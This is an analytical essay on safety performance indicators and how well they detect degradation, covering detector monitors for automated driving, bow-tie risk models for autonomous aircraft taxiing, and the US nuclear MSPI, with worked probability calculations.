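Monitoring for low confidence scores can fail to reveal a missed object, because a detector that overlooks an object completely may not give it any score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used recorded drives and a detector based on lidar (laser ranging) to try to identify frames in which the detector had missed an object. Judging frames by the detector's highest confidence score was worse than guessing. They think this is because busy scenes contain more objects to miss and also more objects that the detector is sure about.

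Their own monitor, TRIM, checks the detector's internal activity over several frames for warning signs. In the test data, the detector missed at least one relevant object in 918 of 6,019 frames. The last column below is calculated from these totals and the published rates.

| Bad frames that TRIM flags | Good frames that it also flags | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 2.7 |
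| 80% | 50.2% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 4.4 |

Every version of the monitor had to flag more than 90% of the good frames to catch 99% of the bad ones. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as a supplement to other evidence, not as a standalone alarm.

A monitor for YOLOv8, the same family of detectors that Herd and Heinemann used, did better on familiar images. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model and rejected images where the two diverged. They set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, up from 64.3% without the monitor.

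With the same threshold, the improvement was much smaller on images with rain, snow or fog, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar types of image, including cartoons and sketches, the figure rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. This is a serious weakness in an SPI, because a claim based on old test data is most likely to be false in unfamiliar conditions. An engineer who measured the monitor's detection power on familiar images would greatly overestimate it for unfamiliar ones.

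Another option is to run two driving systems in the same car and look for disagreements. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, tested SPIs of this kind in the same simulator that Herd and Heinemann used. The SPIs helped identify 104 of 119 hazardous situations, such as driving too close to another vehicle, with 16 false alarms. Many of the 15 misses occurred because a risky situation did not cross the threshold.

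Even this result may be too favorable, because Selva Kumar took the 119 situations from the two systems' combined picture of the road, and a hazard that neither system perceived would probably not be among them. In one scene, both systems missed a bicycle, so comparing their outputs could not have revealed the mistake.

People could also mark the cones in a sample of recorded frames. Their marks would come closest to the simulator's right answers, but marking frames is slow, and a small sample is unlikely to include a rare failure.

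### Waiting for a rare failure

Even a perfect measurement cannot reveal a failure before it happens. Suppose a claim has become false in such a way that the system fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with construction zones. If encounters are independent, the chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the system fails once in 100,000 encounters, the chance that the failure appears in 10,000 encounters is

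1 − 0.99999^10,000 = 9.5%

10,000 encounters without a violation are therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent, because a fleet with the fault would get the same result about 90% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one violation rises to 63% after 100,000 encounters and 95% after about 300,000.

The SPI also has to detect the failure when it happens. If it does so only half the time, *p* is effectively halved, and the chance of an alarm within 10,000 encounters drops to 4.9%.

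An alarm counts toward detection power only if it comes in time to act, so *n* should include only the encounters that happen before the company needs to know. If 100 cars each pass one construction zone a day, they take more than eight years to reach 300,000 encounters, while 3,000 cars at the same rate take 100 days. The failure also happens more often in the larger fleet, which makes a response more urgent.

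Engineers can shorten the wait by measuring something that happens more often than the failure. Suppose the car brakes late for cones 100 times for every time it enters a closed lane. Late braking would then occur once in 1,000 encounters, and engineers would almost certainly observe it within 10,000. This works only if late braking becomes more frequent when the claim is false.

Exposure is a bigger problem when there are many different rare failures. Koopman (2018) compares two systems that each have one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen every kind about ten times and may have fixed them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance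 between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

In the second system, an SPI aimed at one kind of surprise would almost certainly record nothing over the billion miles, but an SPI that counted every unsafe surprise would record about 1,000 in either system. This is a good reason to keep broad indicators high in the safety case.

Ordinary objects can also cause surprises. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop in both cases, but in the second it should wait for the worker to turn the sign before going on. The car could detect the person, the pole and the sign perfectly and still do the wrong thing, without violating any SPI on its detectors.

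### What a quiet SPI leaves open

Ratiu and colleagues describe SPIs as one-sided. A violated SPI means its claim is false, but a claim can also be false without its SPI being violated. The cone detector provides several examples, including the case where it misses four cones out of ten in every frame.

I would qualify the first half of this rule, because a violation refutes a claim only if the measurement is reliable and the claim requires the threshold. A detector with 96% recall will sometimes miss one of two cones, which violates the SPI for that frame even though the claim about recall is still true. A substitute like TRIM would add many alarms for frames in which the detector had missed nothing. Herd and Heinemann's method suits such data better, because under it a violation lowers confidence in the claim without necessarily refuting it.

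The second half is harder to deal with. Ratiu and colleagues raise a doubt about each of their three requirements for sufficient coverage:

- Lagging SPIs should catch every system-level incident, but too many violations of claims may escape the SPIs attached to them.
- Leading SPIs should leave time for a response, but nobody can guarantee this in advance, because the system is complex and its surroundings change.
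- SPIs should cover all the important aspects of the safety case, but a large one may have branches that engineers cannot cover sufficiently.

Counted coverage is somewhat relevant to the last requirement, although it doesn't account for which aspects are important. It doesn't help with the other two, which depend on what the SPIs detect and when. Ratiu and colleagues also consider the more general possibility that no set of SPIs is good enough in an open and changing world.

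### Learning from surprises

Since engineers cannot resolve these doubts in advance, Ratiu and colleagues propose tracking how the SPIs perform in service, using monitors they call meta-SPIs. The first raises an alarm when a loss occurs at the system level but no SPI lower in the safety case has been violated. The second raises an alarm when a higher-level SPI has been violated but none below it has.

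Suppose a safety case has an SPI for hard braking in construction zones and, lower down, another for missed cones. If a car drives into a closed lane and hits a barrier without either SPI raising an alarm, the first meta-SPI raises one. If hard braking becomes too frequent but the cone SPI raises no alarm, the second meta-SPI does, perhaps before anyone is hurt. Engineers can then look for the reason. The threshold may be too loose, the detector may be finding cones too late, or the fault may be in something nobody monitors.

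Waymo's freeway recall involved the same kind of setting. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones. Some had passed signs saying that the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Whether these events would have set off a meta-SPI depends on whether any of Waymo's lower-level indicators had raised an alarm first, and the public recall does not make that clear. An SPI for missed cones might well not have raised one, because a car can detect every cone and still fail to recognize that the road is closed.

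Adding a useless SPI or splitting a leaf can raise counted coverage, but it does not improve a company's record of surprises. Surprises can also expose an assumption missing from the safety case, since a car may crash because of an assumption nobody wrote down. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) treats such gaps in the requirements as inevitable in deployed systems.

A company could also use the surprises to score its lower-level SPIs. If higher-level SPIs were violated 20 times in a year and lower-level SPIs had given a relevant warning in 14 of those cases, their success rate would be 70%, a rough estimate of their combined detection power for failures that become visible higher up. According to Ratiu and colleagues' summary, UL 4600 highly recommends a similar practice, in which companies compare the risk predicted by leading metrics with the results from lagging ones and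 use the comparison to recalibrate the leading metrics.

### Why surprises are not enough

The first meta-SPI raises an alarm only after a loss has occurred. The second can react sooner, but only if the higher-level SPI measures something less serious than a crash. Both do more to prevent the next failure than the current one.

Surprises are also rare in a safe system, so the success rate may rest on very few events. Suppose lower-level SPIs gave warning of all five higher-level violations in a year. Even if they miss 45% of such violations on average, they would have a 5% chance of warning of all five, so a perfect score is compatible with quite poor monitoring.

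False alarms can hide surprises too. Suppose a safety case has 100 lower-level SPIs, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in the week before a crash. The chance that at least one of them goes off is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If any lower-level alarm counted as a warning, most crashes would not count as surprises, even if none of the SPIs could detect their causes. A company could make its record look better by lowering its thresholds until some SPI was nearly always in violation. To prevent this, investigators would have to check that the earlier alarm concerned the same fault as the crash.

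Some failures reach the higher level only when it is too late to fix them. For example, a second computer can mask the failures of the first. If the SPI on the first computer does not work, no indicator or meta-SPI raises an alarm, and the engineers would learn of the problem only when both computers failed together. They need to test such an SPI directly, for example by switching one computer off on a test track.

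When Ratiu and colleagues proposed their meta-SPIs in 2024, they had not validated them and described the set as incomplete. They planned to collect feedback and test it, but no trial seems to have appeared since. Herd and Heinemann discuss the proposal in their 2026 paper but do not test it. Their simulator would be a good place for a first test. Researchers could damage the cone detector in known ways, let the car drive, and count how often it entered a closed lane before the SPI raised an alarm.

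## Autonomous aircraft taxiing: weighting safeguards by their effect on risk

An alarm from the cone detector's SPI lowers confidence in one claim, but it does not show how much more dangerous the car has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) find the same gap in other methods that check a safety case against measurements, which suggest what parts of the argument may have become invalid but not how much the risk has changed. They therefore attach indicators to a risk model as well as to the argument. When a safeguard gets worse, the model calculates how much more likely an accident becomes, so engineers don't have to guess how much each safeguard matters. The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself.

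### A bow tie for the runway

The risk model is a bow-tie diagram. The top event, the moment when operators lose control of a hazard, is in the middle. Its possible causes, called threats, are on the left, and the harmful consequences are on the right. Safeguards, called barriers, sit on the lines between them. Prevention barriers stop a threat from causing the top event, and recovery barriers stop the top event from leading to harm.

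Bow ties are already used in aviation safety cases. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* (Denney, Pai and Whiteside) describes a NASA project that flew several small drones beyond their pilots' sight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the flights after reviewing a safety case that used bow ties to explain how the barriers reduced the risk.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the taxiing system, in which a neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centerline and how far its heading is off. A controller then steers. In the 2024 scenario, the aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without a crosswind. The top event is that the aircraft strays too far from the centerline. The consequence is a lateral runway overrun, in which it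 leaves the side of the runway.

The diagram shows two of the many possible threats: a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the centerline, and markings missing from view. Of the five barriers, runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy and perception failover are meant to prevent the top event, and emergency braking is for recovery after it. Perception failover disengages the neural network once the aircraft's position has deviated by a set distance or for a set time.

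Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it does its job in the given conditions. The calculation runs from left to right. It starts with the probability of each threat and reduces it at every barrier. Where two threats lead to the same event, it adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Denney and Pai give each threat a probability of 5%. With the original barriers, the modeled probability of an overrun in these conditions is 1.60 per 100,000 taxi operations, which they treat as the approved baseline.

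### Four failures in ten operations

Before deployment, perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity was 0.75. Suppose the operator then lets the neural network stay engaged for longer after a deviation, to get more aircraft through the runway. Denney and Pai use the term practical drift for the gradual loss of safety margin that can follow from such trade-offs. Each trade-off looks harmless because the system works better and nobody gets hurt.

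Perception failover fails four times in the next ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai say the metric should still count failures against the original requirement. If the operator relaxed the metric along with the barrier, the data could omit some or all of the four failures, while the percentage of monitored assumptions stayed the same.

Denney and Pai update the integrity with Bayes' theorem. For the type of probability distribution they chose, this amounts to pooling the old and new results:

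(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 = 0.714

The failures also suggest that the markings disappear from view more often than expected. The earlier estimate was equivalent to 10 occasions in 200 operations. Four more in ten operations give

(10 + 4) / (200 + 10) = 14/210 = 6.7%

With both updates, the probability of an overrun rises to 2.39 per 100,000. Denney and Pai measure the change with the risk ratio, which is the current probability divided by the approved one:

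2.386 / 1.5998 = 1.49

The risk has risen by about half, but its official category has not changed. Aviation safety analysts commonly sort risks into a grid with five levels of severity and five of probability, and the old and new figures both fall in the same box, labeled "low". A monitor that raised an alarm only when the category changed would have missed the increase.

Most of the increase comes from the markings. If the probabilities multiply along each path, the published totals imply that about 94% of the baseline risk comes from paths that involve obscured markings. The drop in the barrier's integrity would then raise the risk by only about 13% by itself. The new estimate for the markings would raise it by 31%, and that increase would remain even if the operator restored the original setting and the barrier recovered fully.

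The two updates are not quite consistent. Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been obscured four times, because the barrier was needed and failed four times. But they also credit the barrier with six successes, one for each remaining operation. If the barrier was needed in all ten operations, the markings were obscured ten times, and the risk ratio is about 2.1. If it was needed only four times, it had no successes, its integrity falls to 24/36, or 0.67, and the ratio is about 1.7. The risk rises in every version, but engineers using the method on real data would have to record how often each barrier was needed.

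### Relaxing the brakes as well

Next, the operator allows the aircraft to stray farther from the centerline, so emergency braking starts later and its integrity falls to about 0.96. Denney and Pai omit the data behind this figure for lack of space.

| Situation | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Risk ratio | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.60 | 1 | Low |
| Perception failover relaxed, markings obscured more often | 2.39 | 1.49 | Low |
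| Emergency braking relaxed too | About 24 | About 15 | Medium |

The paper gives a risk ratio of about 10 for the last row, but its probabilities give 15. Ten is roughly the increase from the second row to the third. With either ratio, the risk exceeds the approved level, possibly before any overrun has occurred. At 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, the operator would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without one.

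The totals imply that emergency braking originally had an integrity of about 0.996. Its integrity is now 0.96, so its failure rate has risen from about 0.4% to 4%. Because braking is the last barrier before an overrun, overruns also become ten times as frequent. The dashboard in AdvoCATE, Denney and Pai's safety case software, can list barriers in order of integrity. In this example, such a list would draw attention to perception failover, whose integrity is 0.714, although the change to the brakes increased the risk far more.

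If only one of the five barriers had an indicator, counted coverage would be 20%, whether that barrier was perception failover or emergency braking. In the risk model, however, overruns would become almost four times as frequent as in the baseline if perception failover never worked, and about 250 times as frequent if emergency braking never worked. Nuclear regulators use such ratios, called importance measures, to rank equipment.

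These results don't translate directly into criticality weights that add up to one. Every overrun requires emergency braking to fail, so all of the risk depends on that barrier, and about 94% also depends on perception failover. The model accounts for this overlap by calculating how failures combine instead of dividing the risk into separate shares. It therefore describes layered safeguards better than the weighted sum does.

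The risk ratio does not measure coverage, because a barrier without an indicator keeps its old value in the model. If nobody had measured emergency braking, the calculation would still have used 0.996 and given a ratio of 1.49 when the real ratio was 15. Engineers can look for dangerous gaps with the same calculation by lowering the integrity of each unmonitored barrier in turn and seeing how far off the ratio could be.

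### How often the indicator would raise an alarm

Denney and Pai also derive an indicator for perception failover that tolerates at most two failures in ten taxi operations. They set a cautious lower limit of 0.825 by adding one standard deviation to the tested integrity of 0.75. Eight successes in ten is slightly below that limit.

The paper does not calculate how well this indicator would work, but the calculation is simple if the ten operations are independent. The alarm goes off at three or more failures. If the true integrity is *p*, the chance of an alarm is one minus the chances of zero, one and two failures:

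1 − [*p*¹⁰ + 10(1 − *p*)*p*⁹ + 45(1 − *p*)²*p*⁸]

| True integrity | Chance of an alarm in ten operations |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.75 (the tested value) | 47% |
| 0.714 (the updated estimate) | 58% |
| 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 95% |

The indicator is good at detecting a severe decline. If perception failover worked only half the time, ten operations would almost certainly reveal it. But the indicator would also raise an alarm nearly half the time for a barrier exactly as good as the approved safety case assumed. Such a barrier fails 2.5 times in ten on average, so a limit of two failures is very tight. An alarm is only slightly more likely at 0.714, so the engineers could learn little from one alarm about whether the barrier had declined that far.

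More data would make false alarms more frequent if the engineers kept the alarm limit at the same proportion of failures. With a limit of 20 failures in 100, a barrier with an integrity of 0.75 would set off the alarm 85% of the time. A limit of 32 in 100 would reduce this to below 5% and still detect a drop in integrity to 0.5 almost every time.

In one of Denney and Pai's illustrations, a tenth of all taxi operations take place in these conditions, so the operator would need about 1,000 operations to collect 100 results. If only operations with obscured markings count as a real test of the barrier, and these make up 5% of that tenth, the total rises to about 20,000.

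### An indicator for every quantity

Denney and Pai outline a consistency condition that a set of indicators either meets or fails, rather than a score for how completely the indicators cover the safety case. The safety argument first has to follow the bow tie. In it, the risk of each consequence is acceptable because its causes are under control, and those causes are under control because the barriers work and the threats are as rare as the engineers assumed. Each probability behind these claims should then have an indicator.

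The formal version uses two mappings. *F* takes an argument and extracts its indicators, while *G* takes a set of indicators and builds a skeleton argument around them. Writing *F*;*G* for "first *F*, then *G*", the conditions are

*F*;*G* ≤ *I* and *G*;*F* = *I*

where *I* means no change. Under the first condition, a skeleton rebuilt from an argument's indicators may lack some of the original reasoning but must not conflict with it. Under the second, a set of indicators must come back unchanged after a trip through the skeleton. Denney and Pai intend the second condition to ensure that every quantifiable part of the argument has an indicator.

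The taxiing diagram contains nine such quantities: the probabilities of the two threats, the top event and the overrun, and the integrities of the five barriers. If the threats and barriers are the leaves, an argument with an indicator on each of them has a counted coverage of 7/7, or 100%, but it fails the consistency condition if nobody counts overruns. If the engineers add ten claims without numbers, such as that independent experts reviewed the design, and monitor none of them, counted coverage falls to 7/17, or 41%, but an argument with indicators on all nine quantities still meets the condition.

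The condition also handles the splitting of barriers better than the percentage does. If the engineers split perception failover into noticing the deviation and disengaging the network, and give each part its own integrity, they need an indicator for each part. They cannot make up for a missing indicator by splitting another barrier into many monitored parts.

Meeting the condition doesn't show that monitoring is good, because an indicator that almost never raises an alarm satisfies it as well as a sensitive one. The condition also depends on *F* identifying everything in the argument that engineers could measure. Denney and Pai present it as a first step, and it doesn't yet cover changes to the bow tie itself, such as replacing a barrier.

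### How firm the numbers are

Denney and Pai describe their numbers as illustrative, and some are inconsistent with each other. One example allows one overrun per million taxi operations of all kinds. With a tenth of operations taking place in the scenario's conditions, the paper derives a limit of one overrun per 100,000 of those operations. The baseline of 1.60 per 100,000 exceeds that limit, although the paper assumes elsewhere that the baseline meets the target. The inconsistency does not affect the method, but the figures are unsuitable as estimates for a real aircraft.

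The results also look more precise than they are, because the software passes only the average of each estimate through the model. An integrity of 0.714 based on 42 results has a 90% range of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which includes the original 0.75. The ten operations are therefore not enough to show that the barrier got worse, though the engineers also know that the operator relaxed it, which is a separate reason to think so. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through to the final risk, so that engineers would see a range instead of a single number.

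Pooling the data has another drawback when the barrier has changed. The 32 flight tests used the original setting, but they count for three times as much as the ten operations with the new one. The new operations alone give an integrity of 0.6. Herd and Heinemann's method penalizes violations immediately, so it would give the recent failures more weight.

Emergency braking has the most influence on the result, but its failure rate is the hardest to check because rare failures are hard to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than 0.4% of the time, engineers would need about 750 trials in these conditions without a failure. Perception failover, which matters much less, had 32 tests. Engineers may have other evidence about the brakes.

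Denney and Pai accept that people may reasonably doubt such numbers for rare events, and they suggest that relative measures like the risk ratio partly answer the objection. This is partly right. If the true failure rate of the brakes were ten times the assumed rate both before and after perception failover was relaxed, the error would cancel and the ratio would still be 1.49. But an error in only one of the two rates would not cancel. If the brakes had originally failed 1% of the time instead of 0.4%, the fall to 0.96 would multiply the risk by four instead of ten, and the final ratio would be about 6 instead of 15. The ratio also can't show whether the baseline was safe enough.

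In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues make a more modest claim for the risk model, writing that "The goal is insight, not numbers". I find this defense more convincing, because the engineers learn that they should restore the braking barrier first whether the final ratio is 6 or 15.

A real safety case would also need many more scenarios. These integrities apply only to a wet runway at dusk with low visibility and no crosswind. Calculating the whole system's risk would require combining results from different conditions, which Denney and Pai leave for later work. The 2023 slides also list dependencies between barriers as a future extension. Holding the conditions fixed removes some shared causes of failure but not all of them. For instance, deeper water on the wet runway could both hide the markings and lengthen the braking distance.

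### Risks outside the bow tie

As with weighted coverage, anything that nobody listed has no effect on the result. The 2023 slides show the neural network encountering shadows and a runway intersection without a centerline. If the engineers had left out such situations, every indicator in the model could look normal while the aircraft drifted off course.

Denney and colleagues have a rule that could expose a missing threat. If the consequence becomes more frequent while the threats and barriers all perform as expected, the design is considered incomplete. If the risk exceeds the target, the design is considered unsafe and operation should stop. The rule resembles Ratiu and colleagues' alarm for surprises and has the same weakness, which is that the evidence might arrive very late because overruns are so rare.

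Some claims don't fit naturally in the diagram. The flight tests are useful evidence about the barrier only if they resemble real operations, which Denney and Pai expect the rest of the safety case to justify. This assumption is neither a threat nor a barrier, so it has no weight in the model, but if it is false, several integrities could be wrong at once. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on such claims. This FAA-sponsored report concerns a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to line an aircraft up with the centerline after touchdown. Its arguments connect the hazards to the networks' accuracy and robustness and to the data used for training and testing.

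A more basic objection is that accidents involving AI may not follow a chain from cause to consequence. SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025), a report from an EU-funded aviation project, describes a two-day workshop hosted by the UK Civil Aviation Authority. The 21 participants found bow ties useful for conventional hazards but concluded they are not appropriate for higher levels of automation. Their reasons included the unpredictable behavior of learning systems and the complicated ways people and machines interact. The report suggests several alternatives, including Bayesian networks and a method that looks for unsafe control actions instead of chains of failures.

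The workshop was a discussion rather than a test. The taxiing example addresses part of the criticism because its probabilities change as new data arrive, but the links between events stay fixed. If pilots came to trust the automation and reacted more slowly, several barriers might weaken together, and a model that treats them as independent would underestimate the risk.

Denney and Pai's framework does not appear to have had a field trial since. I think the framework would combine well with Herd and Heinemann's method, because engineers could then track both the risk and their confidence in the claims behind it. For the taxiing aircraft, doubt about whether the flight tests were realistic could increase the uncertainty about perception failover, even though the bow tie has no element for that doubt.

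## US nuclear plants: a safety indicator weighted by risk

Denney and Pai used illustrative numbers for their taxiing aircraft, but US nuclear plants have decades of failure records. Since April 2006, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such records in a public indicator called the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI). The index measures how well emergency equipment works, so it is not a coverage score, which measures how much of a safety case has an indicator. But it weights equipment by risk, much as weighted coverage weights leaves, and NRC researchers found that weights alone gave poor results for both the least and the most important equipment.

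### Estimating core damage frequency

Plant engineers estimate risk with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its main result is the core damage frequency, which is how often they expect the reactor's fuel to suffer serious damage. They list events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, and work out which combinations of further failures would lead to damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in 25 years. In one such case out of 1,000 all its emergency generators fail, and in one out of ten of those the operators can't restore power in time. This combination contributes

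0.04 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000004 per year

or 4 core damage events per million years of operation. The total is roughly the sum over all the combinations that the engineers have modeled.

The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized plant risk assessments for considering only core damage, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious health hazard. The MSPI is narrower still, because the core damage frequency it uses leaves out floods inside the plant, external events such as earthquakes, and accidents while the reactor is shut down.

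### Three ways to rank equipment

Importance measures show how much the core damage frequency depends on one component. Let *F* be the current frequency, *F*₀ the frequency if the component never failed, and *F*₁ the frequency if it were certain to fail.

Fussell-Vesely importance = (*F* − *F*₀) / *F*

Risk achievement worth = *F*₁ / *F*

Birnbaum importance = *F*₁ − *F*₀

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of today's risk that involves a given component failing. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise if the component were broken. Birnbaum importance is the difference in risk between a broken component and a perfect one. Multiplying Birnbaum importance by a small change in the component's failure probability gives the approximate change in core damage frequency, according to NRC slides.

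The measures can rank the same two components differently. In this invented example, the plant has a core damage frequency of 20 per million years.

| | Pump | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failing when needed | 5% | 0.1% |
| *F*₀, per million years | 16 | 19.6 |
| *F*₁, per million years | 96 | 419.6 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 20% | 2% |
| Risk achievement worth | 4.8 | 21 |
| Birnbaum importance, per million years | 80 | 400 |

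The pump accounts for more of today's risk because it fails fairly often. The valve hardly ever fails, but losing it would be much worse. If both failure probabilities doubled, the pump would add 4 core damage events per million years and the valve 0.4. If both rose by one percentage point, the pump would add 0.8 and the valve 4.

This shows that the criticality weights used in weighted coverage are ambiguous. Engineers could read a leaf's share of the risk as Fussell-Vesely importance, which would give the valve a tenth of the pump's weight, or as Birnbaum importance, which would give it five times the pump's weight. Birnbaum importance suits monitoring better, because an SPI is meant to reveal that a claim has become false. An assumption that everyone is confident about resembles the valve, since it contributes little to the estimated risk only because the engineers believe it.

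### The Maintenance Rule

The NRC adopted the Maintenance Rule in 1991, and it took effect in 1996. Plants have to monitor equipment against goals that reflect its importance to safety, or show that preventive maintenance keeps it working. The industry's guide, NUMARC 93-01, uses importance measures to decide which equipment needs closer attention. Equipment is a candidate for high safety significance if it meets any of these tests:

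- its risk achievement worth is at least 2, so losing it would at least double the core damage frequency
- its Fussell-Vesely importance is above about 0.5%
- it appears in the combinations of failures that together make up the top 90% of the core damage frequency.

A panel of experienced staff makes the final decision, partly because the PRA may omit something they know about. Plants then set specific limits on failures or downtime for equipment in the high group and for less significant standby equipment. For the rest, they can rely on plant-wide measures, such as unplanned shutdowns.

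Using several tests protects against the weakness of each. If the valve in the example failed a hundred times less often, its Fussell-Vesely importance would drop to 0.02%, far below the cut-off. Its risk achievement worth would still be about 21, so it would stay in the high group.

### What the index replaced

The NRC also publishes indicators that help it decide how closely to oversee each plant. Before 2006, the indicator for emergency systems was unavailability, the share of time that equipment was out of service. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, published in 2005 after a trial at 20 reactors, describes several problems with this indicator.

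The limits mostly ignored differences between plants. The limit for emergency power was 2.5% both for plants with two diesel generators and for Hope Creek in New Jersey, which had four and a backup gas turbine. The indicator also had no direct measure of unreliability, the probability that equipment fails when needed. If equipment failed a test, the plant often had to assume it had been broken for half the time since the previous test and count those hours as downtime. At Palo Verde 3 in Arizona, one valve failure added 984 hours this way. Unavailability reached 3.0%, twice the limit, although the valve was only a fifth to a tenth as important as the system's pumps.

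A failure in a shared cooling system could also count several times, once for each emergency system that depended on it. Because other organizations defined unavailability differently, plant staff had to track the same data in three ways.

### How the index works

Each plant calculates the MSPI separately for five systems: emergency power, high-pressure injection, heat removal, residual heat removal and cooling water. The formula is

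MSPI = Σ *B* × (unavailability − baseline) + Σ *B* × (unreliability − baseline)

where *B* is the Birnbaum importance from the plant's own PRA. The first sum covers the system's trains, which are parallel sets of equipment, and the second covers components such as pumps, valves and generators. The result approximates how much the core damage frequency has changed because the equipment performed better or worse than the baseline over the last three years.

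Three years may include only one failure or none, so the NRC combines each plant's record with industry experience. At Millstone 2 in Connecticut, a pump driven by a steam turbine failed once in 52 starts. The industry rate for such pumps was 0.9%, and the method gives it about as much influence as 54 extra starts with half a failure:

(1 + 0.485) / (52 + 53.8) = 1.4%

If the pump's Birnbaum importance were 100 per million years (an invented figure), the failure would add 100 × (0.014 − 0.009) = 0.5 per million years to the index. With no failures, the estimate would have dropped to about 0.46%, and the pump would have lowered the index by 0.44 per million years.

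The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) translates the total into a color.

| Color | Increase in core damage frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 per million years | The plant handles any problems under normal oversight |
| White | More than 1 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | More than 10 | The NRC has to take specific action |
| Red | More than 100 | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

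Even a red result leaves some margin before the public faces undue risk, according to the NRC.

### When a low weight hides repeated failures

Hope Creek's diesel generators failed six times between the spring of 2000 and the end of 2002, when about two failures would have been normal, but the index stayed green. The plant had four generators and a gas turbine, so no single generator had much weight, and the failures added only 0.1 to 0.3 per million years to the index. The generators had also spent less time out of service than the baseline, which subtracted about 0.5.

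In about 11% of the 100 systems in the trial, the index would have turned white only after more than 20 failures of any one kind. NRC researchers thought it was unacceptable to allow that many, even if the added risk calculated in the PRA was close to zero. Repeated failures could come from a problem that also affects other systems. They could also mean that components are more likely to fail together than assumed in the PRA, which would make the weight too low. Redundant equipment has a low weight because the engineers expect the other units to work when one fails, and repeated failures are a reason to doubt that.

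The researchers therefore proposed a "backstop", a limit on the number of failures in three years that turns the indicator white whatever the weight. For a group of similar components in one system, it is approximately

4.65 × expected failures + 4.2

rounded to a whole number. If a plant would normally expect one failure, the limit is nine. A draft of the industry's guidance, NEI's *Methodologies for Computing the Unavailability Index, the Unreliability Index* (2005), calls such limits component performance limits, and the NRC's current definition of white still includes exceeding one.

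In 33 of the 100 systems, the weighted index was so insensitive that repeated component failures would have reached the backstop before they turned the index white. Counted coverage of the systems would still have been 100%, because all of them had an indicator. When the researchers increased the weights to allow for shared causes of failure, the number of systems with this problem dropped to 20. In one highly redundant system, this change alone reduced the number of failures needed for a white result from more than 30 to five or six.

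The backstop is not very sensitive either. It guards against an absurd result but would miss most moderate declines. The researchers wanted at most 5% of its alarms to be false, and they counted equipment as degraded only if it failed more than five times as often as the industry average. If failures are independent and one in three years is normal, equipment failing at five times that rate has only a 7% chance of reaching the limit of nine. At ten times the normal rate, the chance is 67%. Hope Creek's six failures would not have reached its backstop, which the formula puts at about 13.

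### When one failure is too many

Very important equipment caused the opposite problem. In 17% to 24% of the systems, a single failure beyond the normal number could turn the index white, even though one extra failure in three years may be chance. The researchers proposed capping the most serious failure's contribution at 0.5 per million years, unless that failure alone would add 10 or more. When an emergency pump at Palo Verde 2 failed once, the cap reduced the index from about 3 per million years (white) to about 0.4 (green).

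The cap also hid a case that inspectors took more seriously. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, the diesel generators had four failures when about 2.3 were normal. The index was about 3 without the cap and 0.8 with it, so the cap changed the rating from white to green. The NRC's inspection program separately evaluated one of those failures and rated it white.

### What the trial showed

The NRC compared the index with inspection results for 77 equipment failures at the trial plants. With the cap, the index rated two of the failures white, one at Braidwood 1 and one in Hope Creek's high-pressure injection system. The inspection program also rated two white, but they were different ones, at Millstone 2 and Salem 1.

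The two methods measure different things, since the inspectors evaluate individual problems and the index covers a system over three years. Still, equal totals are weak evidence that either method identifies the right plants. The NRC's researchers concluded that the index was "highly capable" and consistently better than the old indicator. They had good arguments about the old indicator's faults, but they had also helped develop the index, and their comparison included no independent record of which plants were getting worse.

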